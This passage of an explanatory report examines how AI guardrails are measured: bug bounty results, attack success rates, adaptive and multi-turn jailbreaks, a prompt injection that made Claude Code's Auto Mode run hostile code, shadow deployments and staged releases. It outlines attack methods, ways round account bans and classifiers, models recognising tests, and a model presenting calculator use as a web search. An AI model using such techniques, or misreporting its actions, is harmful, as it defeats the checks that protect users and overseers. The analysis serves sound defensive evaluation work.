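| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 | 0 |

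By the rates alone, participants needed about 53,000 queries for each vulnerability in the first system and 198,000 for the only one in the last. The evidence for this nearly fourfold improvement is weak because the last system's rate is based on a single discovery. The intervals assume that discoveries follow a Poisson distribution, which describes rare events that occur independently and at a steady rate. If a campaign finds one vulnerability, the expected number for a campaign of that size could be anything from 0.025 to 5.57. Dividing both figures by 198 gives the interval in the last row. For the first system, 13 discoveries are compatible with an expected number between 6.9 and 22.2, and dividing by 695 gives 0.010 to 0.032.

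The two intervals mostly overlap, but that does not prove the two systems are equally weak. The first and last campaigns found 14 vulnerabilities between them, and the last accounted for 22% of their combined queries. If both systems were equally easy to break, the last campaign would still have found one or none of the 14 about one time in seven. With only one discovery, the last system's upper limit would have fallen below the first system's lower limit only after about 560,000 queries, nearly three times as many as it received.

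The evidence that reading the question and answer together helps is somewhat stronger, because all three newer systems do this and their results can be pooled. Together they had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old design. If the new design made no difference, a split at least this favourable to it would occur just under 5% of the time. On these numbers, reading the two together probably helped, but the ranking of the three newer systems could easily be due to chance.

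Even these calculations understate the uncertainty, because one person's attempts are not independent. Someone who finds a promising approach may spend the next thousand queries refining it and then file two reports on much the same weakness. If every real discovery produced two reports, the intervals would be about 40% wider. The number of queries is also an imperfect measure of effort. Participants sent the final system about 114 queries an hour. Someone who uses a script to send small variations of a failed attack adds thousands of queries, which lowers the discovery rate without making the guardrail any stronger.

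The campaigns also had different rules. For the two later systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and let participants see sample questions with their marking schemes. It paid extra for very detailed answers and less for attacks that worked on fewer questions. Sample questions make an attack easier to develop, but lower pay for partial success may lead fewer people to report it, and it isn't known which effect was larger.

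The time it took to find a vulnerability is also hard to interpret. The inventors of the four attacks that got the first system to answer every question reported spending an average of 27 hours on each, and the one such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. The only high-risk vulnerability in the final system took 30 hours to find. Cunningham and colleagues point out that every other system had a vulnerability that was found faster. But the fastest of 13 discoveries will usually be faster than a single discovery, even if the two systems are equally hard to break.

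The bounty found no attack that got the two-stage system to answer all eight questions. A footnote in the same paper reports that expert red teamers working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort. The bounty reached 569,000 queries, though possibly after those jailbreaks were found, and its clean result was still a misleading guide to what skilled people could do.

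### What an unclaimed prize means

When someone claims the prize, the developer learns that the guardrail has a weakness and gets a working example to use in fixing it. If nobody claims it, the developer learns only that the participants did not break the guardrail in the time they had and for the money on offer.

The participants were not representative of likely attackers. Anthropic screened applicants for ethics, which is sensible when giving them questions about weapons, but this excludes the people the guardrail is meant to stop. The pay may also have kept away experts with better-paid work. The first bounty paid out $95,000, or about $20 per estimated hour of work, and participants could spend weeks on an attack and earn nothing. The top reward has since risen, and Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak.

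People also tend to look for attacks that earn money. In the first bounty, an answer with half the detail earned the full reward for that question, so participants had no reason to look for a more damaging attack. The later bonus for detail was meant to correct this. As of March 2026, the programme covers only biological questions. An attack that works only for chemical weapons earns nothing, so Anthropic can't learn from an unclaimed prize whether such an attack exists.

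Changing the definition of success can change the result even when the guardrail stays the same. In 2025, Sharma and colleagues defined a universal jailbreak as one that works on the "vast majority" of questions in a field. In 2026, Cunningham and colleagues required only a majority, yet they reported that the final system had no universal jailbreak because no attack answered all eight questions. The one high-risk vulnerability worked on six of the eight, so it was a universal jailbreak by their own definition. Applying that definition to the first bounty would raise its count of universal jailbreaks from zero to at least nine.

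OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) set a stricter rule. It reserved its $25,000 prize for the first person to get ten answers with a single prompt, starting from a clean chat and without triggering the moderation system. A team that needed several prompts could win only $10,000. Under this rule, an attacker who adapts one method to each question does not have a universal jailbreak, even if they get the same ten answers.

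These distinctions now matter politically. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noted in June that Anthropic still claimed nobody had found a universal jailbreak of its Claude Mythos model. The company described an attack that had prompted a US government response as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". That may be accurate, but outsiders would need to see the questions and answers to judge. Participants in Anthropic's bounty sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers the question set and even jailbreaks the company has already fixed, and Anthropic alone decides what earns a reward. Publishing working attacks on a weapons filter would be reckless, but an independent judge could review the entries under the same agreement.

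A bounty also tests a guardrail only where it is running. Anthropic lists its bounty as one of several protections against biological and chemical weapons, along with the classifiers, later monitoring of conversations and access controls. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms Anthropic uses to collect human feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges. Over the same period, Anthropic was offering tens of thousands of dollars to anyone who could get past the same kind of classifier on a system where it was running.

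## Why a low attack success rate can mislead

Suppose the shop's red team sends the repaired agent 1,000 dishonest requests and obtains ten undeserved refunds. The attack success rate is 1%, but a thief can try again after a refusal and may think of attacks the testers did not. The rate also depends on what the shop told the testers to look for, and on whether they sent single messages or held whole conversations.

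### A hundred attempts at 1%

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the result of one attempt has no bearing on the next, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker who tries 100 times will therefore probably get past a guardrail that stops 99% of attempts. Keeping the chance over 100 attempts down to 1% would require an agent that fails only about once in 10,000 attempts.

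Real attempts are not independent, and this can help or hurt the attacker. Suppose two agents each fail 1% of the time. One fails at random. The other fails only on one kind of request in a hundred, such as a claim about a parcel left with a neighbour, and always pays out on it. A customer who picks one kind of request at random and sends it 100 times has a 63% chance of beating the first agent but only a 1% chance of beating the second, because the second agent responds the same way each time. A customer who tries all hundred kinds is certain to find the second agent's weakness. That customer can then use it successfully every time, as can anyone who reads about it online.

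Attackers also learn from refusals, so their fiftieth attempt is usually better than their first. For these reasons, a single overall rate predicts losses poorly. The shop needs to know how many attempts succeeded for each kind of request, and how results changed as the testers gained experience.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

Many published tests leave out this learning because researchers replay a list of known attacks, or run a general-purpose attack program without adjusting it to the guardrail. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of these defences.

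The researchers had four attack methods and chose the one they thought most likely to work against each defence. In the search method, a language model rewrites an attack in many ways, a program scores the results, and the best versions go into the next round. Reinforcement learning works similarly but also retrains the attacking model on its scores. The gradient method calculates how changes to the text would affect the target model, which requires access to the model's internal workings. The fourth method was an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand. The researchers checked the successful attacks themselves.

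Here are some of the results for the automated attacks:

| Defence | How it is supposed to work | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching | Extra markers or a repeated instruction keep the model on the user's task | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | The developers train the model on examples of prompt injection | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | The developers train the model to resist jailbreaks | 100% |
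| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | A separate filter looks for attacks | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate filter looks for attacks | 71% |
| MELON | The model runs twice, once without the user's request, and an action that appears both times raises an alarm | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

With fixed attacks, the success rate had been as low as 1% for the two defences in the first row and 2% for MetaSecAlign. Training on known attacks had made the models resistant to those attacks but to few others. Many of the injections that got past the filters looked like ordinary office instructions, so a filter strict enough to stop them would also have blocked a lot of legitimate material.

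These percentages don't show how the defences rank, because Nasr and colleagues used different test sets and attack methods for different defences. They also can't be compared directly with a rate per attempt, because a search program may revise an attack many times before it arrives at the version that is counted. On a selected group of scenarios, the search method succeeded 69% of the time and people succeeded every time, but the human result covers the whole crowd, so one success by anyone was enough.

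The study shows that a near-zero success rate against old attacks is almost no evidence of how a defence will perform against new ones. The rate can still indicate how well the defence stops careless attackers who copy what they find online, and Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against them. Defences also do not always fail badly under adaptive testing. Participants in Anthropic's bounties could adapt their attacks for weeks, and the classifiers held up far better than the defences in the table.

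### No successes in 720, then ten in 15

Even a test with new attacks can miss what a determined person would find. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to rely on users to approve its riskier actions. Auto Mode replaces most of those prompts with a classifier, which blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Other filters look for planted instructions in what the agent reads. Auto Mode became the default on several subscription plans in August 2026.

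Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The testers wrote 72 prompt injection scenarios, kept them from Anthropic, and ran each one ten times. A success would have meant serious harm outside the test, such as stolen data or financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models running in Auto Mode. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with a comparable automatic reviewer, let through 5.83%.

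Ten runs of one scenario are not ten independent attacks. If each scenario counts once, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of 3/72, so up to about 4% of similar attacks might work. Counting all 720 clean attempts separately would lower that limit to about 0.4%. Trajectory Labs had also refined its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. The attacks were new to the models in the test, but nobody had adjusted them to those models or to Auto Mode.

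The result is also weak evidence about the classifier, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average with no approval step. If that average covers the same three models, two of 2,160 attempts succeeded, which left Auto Mode almost no successful attacks to prevent. Anthropic says the results measure the underlying models, not every safeguard in a real product.

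In a separate, harder test of the classifier, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic studied a set of successful attacks and gave the classifier more information about the environment it was protecting, such as whether a code repository was public. When Apollo repeated the test, including on attacks it had never shown Anthropic, the overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic, since the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. A test result of 0% should not be read as the miss rate on real traffic either.

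In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who blogs as wunderwuzzi, tested whether the zero attack success rate would hold under a targeted attack. He asked the agent to summarise a website he had prepared, and in most runs it ran his code. In *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Crosley reports that two versions of the attack each succeeded in three out of five runs and a third succeeded in four out of five, for a total of ten successes in 15. If the three versions are similar enough to pool, the 95% interval runs from about 38% to 88%. The sample is far too small to give a precise rate, but large enough to show that the attack's success was not a fluke.

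Another outside tester, veganmosfet, had reported a similar result two weeks earlier. In *Prompt Injection Experiments with Opus-5 in Claude Code* (2026), the agent ran untrusted code in six of ten trials with Auto Mode on its default settings.

Both sets of figures can be true because they measure different things. Trajectory Labs averaged over many prepared attacks, while Rehberger developed one attack for this target and repeated it. Suppose Trajectory Labs had added the best version of his attack as a 73rd scenario and it had worked eight times out of ten. The overall rate would have risen from 0% to 1.1%, which would still look excellent in an announcement, even though an attacker who knew which scenario to use would succeed 80% of the time.

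The attacks also worked differently. Willison accepted a reader's point that Rehberger's attack gave Claude no malicious instruction to obey. Rehberger set up the agent's environment so that a series of reasonable-looking steps ended in running hostile code. A filter that looks for planted instructions may find nothing, and a classifier that judges each step separately may approve every one. In a few runs, Claude noticed the hostile program and tried to stop it, but Auto Mode blocked the command.

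According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, Anthropic told Rehberger that the feature was working as designed. In his paraphrase, the company called it "a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". Anthropic had also said in its announcement that Auto Mode does not eliminate risk, and advised users to review important changes to live systems themselves. That position is defensible, but many readers would infer much stronger protection from a chart showing 0.00%. The test supports the claim that unfamiliar attacks built for an older model rarely work. Rehberger advises anyone facing a motivated attacker to run the agent in an isolated environment with restricted internet access, where a wrong decision by the classifier does less damage.

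### What the testers were told

Rehberger set his own goal, but most red teams receive instructions, and the wording affects what they find. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found large differences in the instructions. Some told testers little more than to make the AI behave badly, while others named a particular danger, defined what counted as harm and gave complete examples of attacks. Time limits ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks.

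To measure the effect, the researchers took five sets of instructions from real exercises and rewrote each for three types of harm (physical, psychological and loss of autonomy) and three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. An AI model followed each version to write 100 attacks and used the same method to refine them. The researchers ran every attack against five target models. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 gave usable results. Another model judged whether each answer was harmful.

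Attacks written from instructions with worked examples succeeded 21.7% of the time, compared with 14.4% without them. Attacks succeeded less often when the instructions defined harm (15.1%) than when they didn't (18.7%). The success rate was 18.0% for short instructions, 14.9% for medium-length ones and 19.2% for long ones. Feffer and colleagues suggest that short instructions leave the attacker free to use its own ideas and long ones supply useful material, while medium-length ones restrict the attacker without helping much.

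Naming a specific danger in the attack instruction could also hide a weakness. Against one well-guarded model, GLM-5.2, attacks written from a broad instruction about physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time. When the instruction named a narrower category or one particular harm, the rate fell to about 5%, probably because the developers had guarded most carefully against those dangers. A company that tested only for them would get the lower figure and might miss the broader problem.

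In the researchers' statistical model, changing the type of harm typically changed the odds of a successful attack by a factor of 1.24, while changing the target model changed them by a factor of 1.31. The type of harm testers looked for therefore mattered nearly as much as the model they tested. Two companies that report attack success rates of 5% and 10% may differ only in the instructions they gave their testers.

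The evidence is strongest for the type of harm and the level of detail, because the researchers varied these deliberately. Examples and definitions came with the five original texts, so something else in those texts may explain the differences. The attackers were AI models, and people might react differently. A human expert given a vague brief can ask what it means or ignore it. The main patterns reappeared when the researchers used a more powerful model as the attacker, and again when they used it as the target.

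The shop can address this inexpensively by giving one group of testers a broad goal, such as "get money you are not owed", giving another group a list of known frauds with examples, and publishing both sets of instructions with the results.

### Single questions and developing conversations

A tester can follow good instructions and still send only one message per conversation. Anthropic criticised this practice in a November 2026 paper on safety evaluations, which Ryan quotes in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*: "a model that handles the first message well may respond inappropriately by the fifth".

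Business Standard describes an example from the paper in which a user gradually presents a romance scam as help for a recently widowed relative who wants a financially secure partner. Each question may seem innocent, and only the whole conversation reveals the plan. Anthropic recommends having a second AI model play the user and respond to the tested model, so that each conversation can take a different course. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point.

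That standard is demanding, because a model that gives a bad answer 2% of the time, independently from one reply to the next, would fail about 18% of ten-reply conversations. But it is realistic, since one harmful answer may be all an attacker needs.

Help Net Security's *How attackers use patience to push past AI guardrails* (2025) describes an earlier study by Cisco, which sells network and security products. Cisco tested eight models that anyone can download. It sent each one 1,024 single prompts and then held nearly 500 conversations in which the attacker adapted to the replies. Single prompts succeeded a little over 10% of the time on average, and conversations more than 60%.

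Cisco's later study covered 15 commercial models from five companies, with about 30,000 single prompts and more than 1,400 conversations. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) gives these results:

| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Low single digits | Nearly 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | About 18% | 73% |
| Claude models | Low single digits | 11% to 16% |
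| Nova 2 Lite | Relatively high | About 8% |

A buyer would choose a Claude model based on single prompts alone, but Amazon's Nova 2 Lite based on conversations alone. All three Nova models in the study did better in conversations than against single prompts, so conversation tests cannot replace single-prompt tests. Settings also made a large difference. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast failed 88% of the time in conversations, but turning on its reasoning mode roughly halved that rate. A success rate reported without the model's settings may not apply to the version a customer uses.

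Some of the increase may come from extra attempts rather than gradual persuasion. A five-message conversation gives the attacker five chances, so even a model with no memory of earlier messages would fail more often. Testers could separate the two effects by comparing a five-message conversation with five unconnected attempts at the same forbidden request. If the conversation succeeds more often, the gradual approach itself is helping. The total matters to developers either way, but the fix depends on the cause. A limit on repeated requests addresses extra attempts, while gradual persuasion calls for a filter that considers the whole conversation.

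Mistakes by the judge can also make the attack success rate too low. Companies often use language models to mark the answers because people cannot read tens of thousands of conversations. According to Business Standard, Anthropic says that such a judge may mark an answer as safe because it includes a warning, even though it also contains harmful information. Anthropic recommends checking automatic marks against those of human experts. The shop could do this by having staff read a random sample of the conversations that its judge passed.

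### When a model recognises a test

A test can also become less informative if its questions appear in the model's training data. The model may refuse those questions because they are familiar but still answer new ones with the same purpose. Anthropic's paper recommends fresh and varied test material for this reason.

New questions can also contain clues that they are part of a test. In the shop's fixed test set, every order number might begin with three zeros and every customer might write in tidy sentences. An agent that has learned to associate such messages with tests may treat them more cautiously than real ones, so the shop would underestimate how often the agent fails. The shop could also overestimate failures if the agent treats an obviously invented request as harmless fiction and complies.

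The shop could check by sending the same dishonest requests in two forms, one that looks like a test and one that copies the style of real customers, with ordinary names, dates and order histories. If the agent paid out on 1% of the first kind and 4% of the second, the 1% would be a poor guide to real losses. The agent might have recognized the tests, or it might have misread some of the untidier messages. To find out which, the shop would have to make the messages equally easy to read and change only the clues that they come from a test.

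### Do testers have it too easy?

All these problems can make a safeguard look stronger than it is. Defenders reply that tests can also make it look weaker, because testers often have advantages that real attackers lack. Nasr and colleagues gave their search program the filters' confidence scores, which showed when an attack was getting closer to succeeding, and they set no tight limit on computing power. Participants in Anthropic's public demo had instant feedback, and red teams often keep accounts that a company would normally close.

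Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker these advantages. Security researchers usually assume that an attacker knows how a system works, because designs leak and are hard to make secret again. The team wanted to find out whether the defences worked at all, and did not try to measure the resources needed to break them. They think a defence should not count as secure if an attacker with a cluster of ordinary processors can break it within a day.

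In their test of MELON, knowing the design raised the attacker's success rate from 76% to 95%. Secrecy therefore helped, but an attacker who didn't know the design still succeeded about three times in four. Both attackers received feedback on their attempts, so the comparison can't show how much a lack of feedback would have slowed them down.

Account bans can make a larger difference. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and each failed attempt has a 10% chance of getting the account closed. The attacker's chance of succeeding before being banned is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.10), or about 9%, compared with 63% after 100 attempts without bans. But an attacker who can open ten accounts, one after another, has about a 62% chance, so the benefit of bans depends on how well the company stops banned people from returning.

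The defenders' reply is therefore stronger for a service that runs on the company's own computers, where the company sees each attempt, links it to a person and acts before that person succeeds. It is stronger still when the attacker is a novice trying to make a weapon, who cannot quickly check whether the answers are right.

Banning accounts that repeatedly attempt attacks does not protect a model that people can download, because they can attack their own copy as often as they like. Bans are also weak against prompt injection. Anyone can subscribe to a commercial agent and practise on it with harmless code, as Rehberger did. By the time a criminal puts the finished attack on a website, the failed attempts are over, and the account that runs the code belongs to the victim.

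The shop can test the reply itself. It gives half its testers the refund policy, immediate feedback and as many accounts as they want. The other half get three accounts each, which the shop closes when it sees suspicious requests. If the first group makes $30 an hour and the second makes nothing, secrecy and bans provide most of the protection. The shop would then have to test how easily a thief can open a fourth account.

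## Running a safeguard on live traffic before relying on it

In a shadow deployment, a guardrail classifies real messages, but its decisions have no effect. Developers can then count the honest customers it would turn away, which red teaming doesn't measure, before any of them is denied a refund.

### From a copy of the traffic to a working block

Suppose the shop buys a filter that scores each refund request from 0 to 1 for signs of fraud. During the shadow run, requests go to the agent as usual, and the software sends a copy of each to the filter. It also logs the score, the filter's version and what the agent did. After four weeks and 20,000 requests, staff read a random sample of the high-scoring requests to see how often an alarm would have been wrong. They also read a sample of the low-scoring ones, in case the filter misses some common kind of fraud.

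Next, the shop sets the threshold. Staff estimate from the samples that a threshold of 0.7 would have stopped 60 frauds and 240 honest requests. Nearly all requests are honest, so the false refusal rate would be about 1.2%, above the shop's 1% limit. A threshold of 0.9 would have stopped 50 frauds and 20 honest requests, a rate of 0.1%. The shop chooses 0.9 and accepts that ten more frauds will get past the filter. It then checks this threshold on a fifth week of traffic, because a setting that suits the first four weeks may do worse in the next. The filter starts to block requests only after this check, at first for a small share of customers.

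A threshold set on public data might not have carried over to the shop's own traffic, though setting it that way would have saved time. Cunningham and colleagues set two of Anthropic's classifier systems to refuse 0.1% of the exchanges in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%, so two systems with the same refusal rate on public conversations differed by a factor of nearly two in use.

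### Anthropic's December run

Anthropic ran the final version of its classifiers as a shadow deployment on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The classifiers flagged 0.05% of queries. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, which cleared more than 99% of the exchanges it received. Cunningham and colleagues describe the flagged queries as "refused", although a shadow deployment doesn't block queries.

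The 0.05% includes any real attempts to get weapons advice, so it is not a false refusal rate. It is also an average over all users, most of whom never ask about chemistry or biology. In an earlier experiment, Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. If 1% of queries were scientific and all the flags were on those queries, 1 in 20 scientific queries would be flagged. A company can check for this by counting flags separately for each subject.

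### Where the 0.38% came from

The 0.05% and an earlier figure of 0.38% measure different things, though people often compare them, which makes the new system look almost eight times less intrusive. Sharma and colleagues reported a 0.38-percentage-point increase in Claude's refusals, based on a random sample of 5,000 conversations, and the increase was not statistically significant.

An increase of 0.38 percentage points in 5,000 conversations is 19 extra refusals. Suppose Claude refused 3% of conversations anyway, or about 150. Two samples of 5,000 conversations would then typically differ by about 17 refusals by chance, so the true increase could have been zero or well above 0.38 points. A sample of 5,000 is also far too small to measure a flag rate of 0.05%, since it would contain only two or three flags. A month of live traffic gives a much more precise figure.

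The 0.38% is an increase in refusals, though the later paper cites it as a refusal rate on production traffic. It therefore leaves out requests that Claude would have refused anyway, whereas the 0.05% is a flag rate and counts every exchange the classifiers flag. The 0.05% is better compared with the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues list for their own version of the older design, and it is about a third lower. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the systems guarded different Claude models, whose users may have asked different things.

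The two systems in between flagged less than the final one, 0.038% and 0.036%. Anthropic accepted somewhat more flags than the two-stage system produced because the final system's classifiers cost about an eighth as much to run.

### Why most alarms can be false

A low flag rate doesn't mean that most flags are right. The following figures are illustrative, apart from the flag rate. In 10 million exchanges, a rate of 0.05% produces 5,000 flags. Suppose 100 of the exchanges are harmful and the classifiers catch 95 of them. The share of flags that are correct is

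95 / 5,000 = 1.9%

The other 4,905 flags fall on harmless exchanges. The classifiers catch 95% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly flag only about one harmless exchange in 2,000, yet more than 98% of their flags are false, because harmless exchanges are so much more common. If there were 1,000 harmful exchanges and the classifiers caught 950, 19% of the same 5,000 flags would be correct. A company therefore needs some idea of how common misuse is to work out how reliable its flags are.

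Staff need 250 hours to read all 5,000 flags at three minutes each, and they see about 50 false alarms for each real one. Reviewers who have read fifty harmless chemistry questions in a row will tend to expect the next one to be harmless. The company can show them the highest-scoring exchanges first and plant known harmful ones to check their attention, as the shop did with its approvers.

A flag is a reasonable ground for withholding one answer, since the user can rephrase the question or complain. The company needs more evidence before it acts against the user, such as repeated flags or a human review. If it closed accounts after a single flag, almost every closed account would belong to someone who had done nothing wrong.

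The same shadow run would reveal very little about missed attacks. In the example, five harmful exchanges are among the almost 10 million that the classifiers let through. Staff who read 10,000 of these at random would have about a 1 in 200 chance of finding any of the five.

### When the system can act

An agent needs a different arrangement, because its mistakes can include wrong payments, deletions and emails. In the shadow mode Qi and colleagues describe, the agent receives real inputs, but the surrounding software blocks any action that would change the outside world. If the shop's agent tries to refund $60 and email the customer, the payment software records the amount and the account but pays nothing, and the mail software holds the message without sending it. Staff handle the real request, as in the shop's first shadow run, and reviewers compare what the staff did with what the agent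 tried to do.

Reviewers need to see the agent's earlier steps as well as its final one. Qi and colleagues want the record to include at least the model and tool versions, a summary of the plan, every tool call with its details, the permission checks, the results and any human approvals. With this record, the shop can tell whether the agent checked the order history before approving a refund.

Blocking an action can change what the agent does next. An agent that requests a refund, for example, needs a reply from the payment software. If it gets a false confirmation, it continues as if the refund had been made. If it gets an error message, it may try again or do something it would never do in normal use. The longer the task, the less the recorded actions resemble what the agent would have done without the block.

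OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes one solution, in which a second language model generates the tools' replies. OpenAI used 120,000 records of its employees' work with coding agents to simulate how agents built on a newer model would behave. At first the invented replies were easy to spot, and when another model had to tell simulated work from real work, the simulation passed as real only 11.6% of the time. OpenAI then gave the simulator the original record, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool replies and read-only access to some outside sources. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks before releasing GPT-6 Astra.

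Developers can also test a safeguard for agents on recorded actions. gu-log (2026), a blog, reports that Anthropic ran the classifier behind Claude Code's Auto Mode on 10,000 real tool calls. The first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of them, and the full system wrongly blocked 0.4%. If the classifier checked 200 actions in a task, each with an independent 0.4% chance of being wrongly blocked, the task would have a 55% chance of at least one false block. Anthropic explains that standard rules let most actions through, including file reads and searches, before they reach the classifier.

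### Checking the forecast after release

OpenAI uses a similar replay for ordinary chats. It takes a real conversation, removes the old model's last answer and has the new model write another. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used such replays to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in 20 ways, such as deceiving users about its tools. They fixed the forecasts before looking at the real counts, which they got by running the same automatic graders on traffic after release. This procedure tests a model rather than a filter, but a company could use it to check whether a shadow run had predicted false refusals correctly.

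Across several releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replays correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Replays also avoid much of the problem of models recognising tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for real ones, whereas it recognised traditional tests almost every time.

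The forecasts did less well for behaviour that had hardly changed. On the main statistical test, Williams and colleagues found no evidence that the replays beat simply assuming each rate would stay the same. They had updated their method after GPT-5.4's release, but before seeing the results. The worst error concerned a model using its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Most of the large errors arose because the replays of real conversations ran on simulated software that differed slightly from the live service.

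### Widening access to a browser agent

A staged release tests more than a shadow run, because the safeguard takes effect and users respond to it. Anthropic released its browser agent, Claude for Chrome, in stages. The agent can read web pages, click buttons and fill in forms using the accounts a user has logged into, so a prompt injection on one page can affect the user's email or money.

In August 2025, Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* announced a trial with 1,000 Max plan subscribers. The company asked for volunteers who didn't use their browsers for safety-critical or sensitive work. It blocked Claude from financial sites and some other categories of site, and Claude asked for confirmation before risky actions such as purchases. Anthropic had already run 123 attack tests covering 29 scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them.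 On a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, new defences reduced the rate from 35.7% to 0%.

Willison (2025) called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that it was wise to release such an agent without complete protection. The tests ran in an autonomous mode, without the confirmations that most pilot users would see, so the risk to a careful user was probably lower. But the agent still failed about one time in nine, which is why Anthropic began with 1,000 people.

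The trial widened twice, and each time Anthropic published results from a different test:

| Stage | Who could use it | Test | Without added safeguards | With them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | 123 prepared test cases | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | All Max subscribers | Automated attacker that adapts, against Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| 2026 | All paid plans | Attacks from professional red teamers, against Claude Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |

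The success rates in the table, which fall from 11.2% to 0%, are not directly comparable because the tests, the models and the safeguards all changed. In November, Anthropic also tried the August safeguards against the new automated attacker. With Opus 4.5, those safeguards reduced the attacker's success rate only from 8.0% to 7.6%, so most of the improvement came from safeguards that Anthropic had added since August.

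By 2026, no attack in Anthropic's initial test succeeded against its newest models, even without extra safeguards, so the company retired the test and built a harder one. In November 2025, Anthropic had reported a 1.4% failure rate for Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards, a result that helped persuade it to open the agent to all Max subscribers. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that Opus 4.5 with the strongest safeguards from that month failed 16.7% of the time on the harder test, about twelve times the earlier rate. The two rates are not directly comparable, because some of the new attacks may not have existed in November and Anthropic had also changed the model's settings and the grading.

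On the harder test, the latest safeguards stopped every attack on Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5, while 0.3% of attacks on Fable 5 succeeded, all in low-severity scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports another 0% attack success rate for Opus 5, across 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts still succeeded 2.0% of the time.

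All these rates come from prepared attacks. The pilot was meant to show which sites people visit, what they ask for and what malicious content they encounter. Anthropic says it trains its models on attacks found through real-world monitoring, but neither of its later announcements gives the number of attacks that users encountered or the number that succeeded. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the pilot contributed to the decision to widen access.

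The safeguards also changed between the pilot and the general release. Pilot users normally confirmed risky actions themselves, but in the general release a classifier approves actions it considers safe unless the user turns this off. The classifier uses the same mechanism as Auto Mode in Claude Code, which Rehberger's targeted attack got past in 10 of 15 runs. Months of safe use with human confirmation would be weak evidence that a version mostly without it is safe.

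### Restricting what Astra would do

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages, by function as well as by user. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, that the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. It limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of "alpha testers" and planned to give access for defensive use later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The more restricted general version came out two days later. It went first to selected organisations, and paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were due to get it within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

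Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI warned the safeguards might flag legitimate activity, including long-running tasks with no obvious connection to hacking. In ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a user might be able to review a paused action and continue, but a task running through the developer interface would stop. A false alarm would therefore disrupt a business that built Astra into its own software more than a person using ChatGPT or Codex.

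Vetted security professionals can show OpenAI where its safeguards are too strict, because their legitimate work closely resembles an attack. But OpenAI chose them partly because they were unlikely to attack anyone, so a month without misuse among them would not show what criminals could do with the same access. That evidence has to come from red teaming. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The classifiers and other safeguards have to handle the 8.5% that Astra did not refuse.

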